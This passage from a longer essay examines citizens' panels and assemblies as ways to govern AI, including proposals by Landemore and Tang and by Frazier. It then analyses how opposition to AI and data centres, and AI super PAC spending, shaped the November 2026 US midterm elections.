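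The board seems to have overestimated the danger, as did many of the scientists. But its mistake did little harm. Researchers lost about seven months and had to do some extra monitoring, and the council could relax the rules later. If the board had approved the research without conditions and been wrong, people might have died.

Cambridge is an encouraging example, but people remember it partly because it went well. The board also had two advantages that an assembly on AI would lack. The laboratory was inside the city, so the council could enforce the board's decision. The question was also manageable, because members had to decide only whether to allow one class of experiments and on what conditions, and were not asked to estimate the probability of an epidemic.

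### Citizens' panels on AI

Governments, charities and companies have since held many panels on AI itself. The five below give a fair idea of the range.

| Panel | Members | Question | What came of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two English citizens' juries, 2019 | 36 | When should an AI system have to explain its decisions, even at some cost in accuracy? | The data protection regulator drew on the answers for its official guidance |
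| People's Panel on AI, Britain, 2023 | 11 | What should happen next, after a week of public events around the AI Safety Summit? | Recommendations, including a global body for AI and a larger role for citizens |
| Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans, online | What rules should a chatbot follow? | Anthropic trained an experimental model on the answers |
| Meta and Stanford University, 2023 | About 1,500 people in four countries | How should chatbots behave? | Advice to Meta |
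| Belgian citizens' panel, 2024 | 60 | What part should AI play in the European Union? | Recommendations to ministers |

The English juries show that people given a well-chosen question can make judgements about values that engineers could not make for them. Members mostly preferred accuracy when AI was diagnosing strokes or matching kidneys to patients, but they cared more about explanations when it was choosing whom to hire.

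Anthropic's exercise resembled a large online vote more than a deliberation, but it had the most direct effect on an AI system. People proposed rules and voted on each other's proposals. About half of the resulting rules overlapped with the company's own. The model trained on them showed less social bias than one trained on the company's rules and did equally well on tests of language and mathematics. Anthropic did not have to use the result in its commercial products.

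It is harder to tell how much these panels changed their members' minds, because most published only recommendations. The Stanford forum did poll its participants before and after. Afterwards, majorities in all four countries thought that AI had had a positive effect, and accepted human-like chatbots as long as users know what they are talking to.

None of the five was mainly about extinction or a permanent loss of control. The British panel came closest, since it met alongside a summit that emphasised existential risk, but its recommendations were mostly about how to govern AI in general. The choice of question may matter more than anything that happens during the discussions. Meta, for example, asked people how its chatbots should behave, and a company has little reason to ask whether it should build superintelligence at all.

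The size of a panel also matters. If 60 per cent of the public would support a measure after hearing the evidence, a panel of 11 people chosen by lot would still have a majority against it about one time in four. With 101 people, this would happen about one time in fifty.

Related panels have made ambitious proposals but had little power. Canada's Citizens' Assemblies on Democratic Expression recommended a regulator for digital services, an ombudsperson and openness about decisions made by algorithms, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*. The Canadian government proposed a regulator and an ombudsperson for online harms in 2024, but the bill died before Parliament voted on it. The same essay series warns that online consultations can attract many participants without giving them real influence.

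### Landemore and Tang's global assembly

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang (2026) propose an assembly that could influence the pace of AI development worldwide. It would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI companies and national governments. Landemore and Tang, who was Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs, had already called for "ambitious, global, and democratic solutions" in a 2023 Fortune article. Their new essay came out eleven days after Dario Amodei's call to pace frontier AI development, and it explains why the companies can't act on that call alone.

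They describe a race among American companies inside a larger race between the United States and China. The main argument against binding rules is that China would win if the companies slowed down. So the international race gives the companies an excuse to keep racing each other, and ending it would remove that excuse.

Landemore and Tang think a race between countries to build AI is more like a stag hunt than the prisoner's dilemma many people take it for. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The stag hunt comes from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Any one of them could leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, and the others would then go hungry. Everyone would prefer a share of the stag, so a hunter leaves only if he stops trusting the rest. In the same way, a country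 would prefer a shared slowdown to a lead in a race that might kill everyone, but it would slow down only if it trusted its rival to do the same.

Whether they are right depends on how dangerous the two governments think a race would be. Suppose a shared slowdown removes the danger and is worth 80 points to a country. If there is no catastrophe, racing alone is worth 100 points, racing against a rival is worth 50, and falling behind is worth 20. A catastrophe is worth zero points to everyone.

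| Chance that a race ends in catastrophe | If the rival slows down | If the rival races | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Slowing down is worth 80, racing 95 | Slowing down is worth 19, racing 47.5 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| 30% | Slowing down is worth 80, racing 70 | Slowing down is worth 14, racing 35 | Do what the rival does |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma and the second is a stag hunt. On these invented figures, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt when the risk reaches 20 per cent. At a 30 per cent risk, a government should slow down if it is at least 68 per cent confident that its rival will. At a 50 per cent risk, it needs to be only 33 per cent confident.

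In a stag hunt, each side mainly needs assurance that the other is keeping its word. Landemore and Tang say this requires verification and a witness everyone believes. The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could provide some of the verification. But the companies would hire these evaluators and set the limits they check, so a rival government has little reason to believe them. An assembly that answers to neither the companies nor a government might be a more credible witness.

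This is a clever answer to the claim that only a world government could slow AI down. But assurance would not stop a government in the first row of the table, which would race even if it trusted its rival completely. President Trump has dismissed the warnings about AI as exaggerated, so his administration may well be in that position. If so, an assembly would have to raise the administration's estimate of the risk before the assembly's assurances could matter.

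### Enforcement, briefing and speed

A global assembly couldn't force anyone to obey it. Landemore and Tang's reasoning implies that it wouldn't need to, but a government that estimates the risk at 5 per cent could ignore the assembly and lose only some goodwill.

Governments could also find the assembly hard to accept because of its membership. Of 100 people drawn at random from the world's population, about 17 would come from China and four from the United States. American politicians might refuse to let such a group judge American companies, and the Chinese members might not feel free to disagree with their government. Giving each region a fixed number of seats would help with the first problem but not the second.

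*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, by the legal scholar Kevin Frazier (2026), proposes a national council with more leverage over companies. Its members, 100 randomly selected Americans, would serve for two years and choose three "constitutions", documents that set out the values an AI model should follow. Companies would have to adopt one of the three to win certain federal contracts. They could refuse, but few would want to lose the government as a customer. However, the council would not control how fast companies develop models, so it is no substitute for a global assembly.

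Frazier's plan would also leave such a body open to capture by experts. Members would begin with three months of briefings, and AI experts in government and industry would compile the material. A federal agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would probably vet it. If these experts presented the risk of extinction as either obvious or absurd, the 100 members, all new to the subject, could hardly tell whether that was accurate. They would all have learned about AI from the same documents, so their errors would be strongly correlated. The debate in Cambridge suggests that letting scientists who disagree choose their own evidence and question each other in front of the members would partly solve this problem.

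*Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, an essay in favour of choosing citizens by lot, claims that random selection protects against capture. Random selection makes it difficult to bribe the members or fill the room with activists, but it does not stop an interested party from writing the members' briefing.

Deliberation may also be too slow. The Cambridge board took months to consider one type of laboratory, and AI companies release new models more often than that. The same essay says citizens' panels can reconvene quickly, citing ten European panels with about 2,000 members in total. These panels show that people from many countries can deliberate together, but not that they can do so within days of an incident like the attack on Hugging Face.

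*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that an assembly could meet before an emergency and set limits on what officials may do when one comes. For example, it could allow the government to shut down an AI system for up to 30 days without a court order. Officials could then act quickly within those limits, and the assembly could review afterwards whether they had acted legitimately. Members would still have to foresee the kind of emergency they were writing rules for, which would be difficult.

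A campaign called the Citizens' Track is trying to give deliberation a permanent place in international AI policy. About 30 organisations support it, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and Ugandan Women in AI, according to its website, Citizens' Track on AI. It launched a white paper in July 2026, with events in Geneva, and later that month published recommendations for the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a United Nations forum. In September it was holding workshops to design a toolkit for local assemblies. This work is all preparation, and the campaign has yet to show that governments will listen. A separate global citizens' assembly was already being planned in early 2025, but Patel and Wilson (2025) wrote in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* that it would begin with climate change.

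### The elections of November 2026

Tens of millions of Americans voted in the midterm elections on 3 November 2026, and Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress. They also took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans after campaigning against data centres, the vast buildings full of computers that AI systems run on. Many data centres are being built in all three states, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

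Voters in ten states also decided directly on 41 local measures to restrict data centres. Arria (2026), in *The GOP Wasn't the Only Midterms Loser*, reports that they approved 40. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews of industrial projects, according to the Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. Other counts differ slightly because trackers included different measures and some results came in late. NDTV Profit reports that 43 cities voted for restrictions.

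The result was lopsided, but only some of the 40 successful measures banned data centres or paused their construction. Others limited energy use, required a local vote before building or merely advised officials to act. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes heavy regulation of AI, points out that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio. Places where people get a measure onto the ballot are also likely to be more hostile to data centres than the rest of the country.

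Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports that 76 per cent of voters in NBC's exit poll said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. About two-thirds thought AI would do society more harm than good.

In the same exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial factor (23 per cent) or a major one (33 per cent) in their vote for Congress, which became the most quoted figure of the election. Yet in an October poll by the New York Times and Siena, under 1 per cent called them the most important issue in their vote. The Cato Institute also cites a Gallup poll in which AI and data centres ranked tenth out of eleven issues, and notes that AI came last in several of NBC's own exit polls, behind the cost of living and corruption.

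These results are compatible, because a person can call any number of issues "major" but can name only one as the most important. If 100 voters all considered both grocery prices and AI major factors but cared slightly more about prices, AI would score 100 per cent on the first kind of question and zero on the second. So the 56 per cent is good evidence that many people were thinking about AI, but not that it decided their votes. The question also combined AI with data centres, so someone angry about their electricity bill would have given the same answer as someone afraid of extinction.

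### What the funding groups spent and won

Two rival networks of super PACs tried to influence who would write the rules for AI. Super PACs are committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but can't coordinate with candidates. Public First, whose funders include Anthropic and Amodei, wants stricter regulation. Leading the Future, whose backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, wants light national rules that override state laws. People who want to stop AI development altogether had no comparable group supporting them, since both networks promote AI and get most of their money from the technology industry.

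Reports of how much the groups spent vary widely.

| Amount | Source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Over 50 million dollars | Curi | Both networks' super PACs, in nearly 50 races |
| 79 million dollars | A tracker cited by Stan | AI super PACs, across 68 House and Senate seats |
| At least 117 million dollars | NDTV Profit | Public First's own total of over 63 million, plus at least 54 million from Leading the Future |
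| 140 million dollars | NDTV Profit | What Leading the Future said donors had committed to it |

The lowest figure comes from Curi (2026), in *Three questions that will define AI's political power*, published on election day. The tracker, run by the writer Molly White, appears in Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. The 140 million dollars was promised, not spent. The gap between 79 and 117 million is harder to explain, but the higher total probably includes spending outside races for Congress, such as the more than 2 million dollars Leading the Future spent on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida. Sources could also differ on whether to count a transfer as spending by the group that made it. For example, Public First gave 3 million dollars to another committee that supported Scott Wiener, a candidate in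 California, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

The reports also differ on how much support went to Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina who lost her race. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* says she received over $2 million, but that figure covers only one committee in the network, American Mission. Adding a linked committee, Building the Future, brings the total to $4.8 million.

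*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that pro-AI groups struggled to turn money into victories. Leading the Future backed 48 candidates for Congress, and 41 won (85 per cent), compared with 10 of Public First's 17 (59 per cent). These figures overstate Leading the Future's influence, because many of its candidates had safe seats and would have won without its help, while most of those in close races lost.

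The most expensive fight was in June, over the Democratic nomination for a House seat in Manhattan. Alex Bores had co-written New York's law on AI safety. Leading the Future spent more than 8 million dollars against him, Public First spent about 15 million supporting him, and he lost. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry's supporters did not gain an ally. The fight also cost Leading the Future a planned second donation of 25 million dollars, which Brockman withdrew after an outcry among OpenAI's employees. In October Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working, according to Stan.

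Candidates backed by Leading the Future don't always side with its donors afterwards. Donalds came out in favour of state AI rules that the donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's main beneficiaries, called for federal "guardrails" and said AI could "destroy our kids". But donors who want to prevent regulation need far fewer allies than those who want to pass it. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators can block one, while passing one also takes a majority in the House and a president who won't veto it.

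Elon Musk spent over $445 million on these elections, nearly four times as much as both AI networks combined. In Texas, where much of the money went, Republicans lost almost every statewide race.

### What the votes expressed

Most of the anger at data centres was about things people could see or pay for. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) found that concerns about electricity rates, water and jobs cut across party lines. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres also stood for people's fear of being replaced by AI and the "corruption" of technology oligarchs. He didn't mention extinction, even though he campaigns for AI safety.

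CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* reports that, in exit polls, people who thought AI would do more harm than good opposed having a data centre nearby, while those who thought it would help society were more open to one. But none of these questions mentioned extinction, and a person can expect AI to harm society without expecting it to end humanity.

Candidates rarely mentioned existential risk from AI. The two big networks mostly avoided AI in their advertisements, according to Curi, so people who saw them had little chance to vote on it. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, was an exception. He wanted to ban superintelligence and called AI the most important issue of the election, but he tied it to jobs and the cost of living. Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator from Georgia, also raised the risk in his victory speech, but as much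 to criticize the rich as to warn about AI. He attacked "tech titans" for building bunkers while warning that AI might cause human extinction.

The national swing to the Democrats makes it hard to tell how much AI contributed to any particular result. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated members of Congress on their support for AI and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were "boosters". This would suggest that voters punished support for AI only if boosters were less common among the other House Republicans. If 85 per cent of all House Republicans were boosters, one would expect about 13 among the 15 who lost even if AI had no effect on the vote. Newsweek also found that the two parties' average views differed sharply only on data centres, and were close on AI safety, jobs, regulation and national security.

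Voters who considered AI and data centres important were more likely to choose Democrats, but this doesn't show that the issue persuaded them. Committed Democrats may have called it important because their candidates kept talking about it. Climate Power, an environmental group, commissioned an exit poll that gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on data centres among voters in competitive races, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). The group wanted Democrats to campaign on data centres, which is a reason to treat its figure with some caution.

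CBS News has more useful evidence, because it looked at people whose party loyalty conflicted with their opinion. Most Republicans also opposed having a data centre in their area, yet they mostly voted for Republican candidates, so party mattered more, at least for them. A better test would compare the swing in places that faced a new data centre with the swing in similar places that didn't.

The local ballot measures are much clearer, since people voted only on data centres. They were a poor way to act on a fear of extinction, though. A single town's ban removes almost none of the risk, because the developer can build in another town or abroad. Google, for example, announced a 15-billion-dollar expansion in Malaysia. The effect could be larger if enough places refused data centres to make computing power scarce, but most supporters had other good reasons for their vote, such as cheaper electricity.

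### What politicians have done since

The threat of losing an election can change policy, and some politicians changed course before anyone voted. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had said his state would be the "epicenter of AI development", but as opposition grew he announced that it would stop issuing new permits for data centres. The advocacy group Public Citizen found that the state was still issuing some, and officials then shut down the automatic system responsible. Abbott still lost to Gina Hinojosa, who had said his permit pause was one "in name only".

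As of December 2026, the winners have made many promises but have had little chance to keep them, because the new Congress doesn't meet until January 2027. Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national ban on new data centres. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, reports that Senator Ed Markey said technology executives would need to "plant new forests" to supply the paper for Congress's subpoenas. Representative Valerie Foushee, whom Public First supported, promised rules for chatbots and national standards for transparency.

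The new House will include two people who have written major AI laws, Wiener in California and Manny Rutinel in Colorado. Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican whom Public First also backed, has introduced a bill on testing AI systems for nuclear-related risks. Her bill is closer to concerns about catastrophe than anything about data centres is, but it doesn't deal with loss of control. Any federal law will need either the signature of a president who prefers voluntary rules or enough votes to override his veto.

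States may therefore act first. Their legislatures have considered more than 1,000 AI bills over the last two sessions, according to the Cato Institute. Hinojosa has promised to pause data centre construction in Texas, which accounts for about a quarter of the US capacity due to open by 2030.
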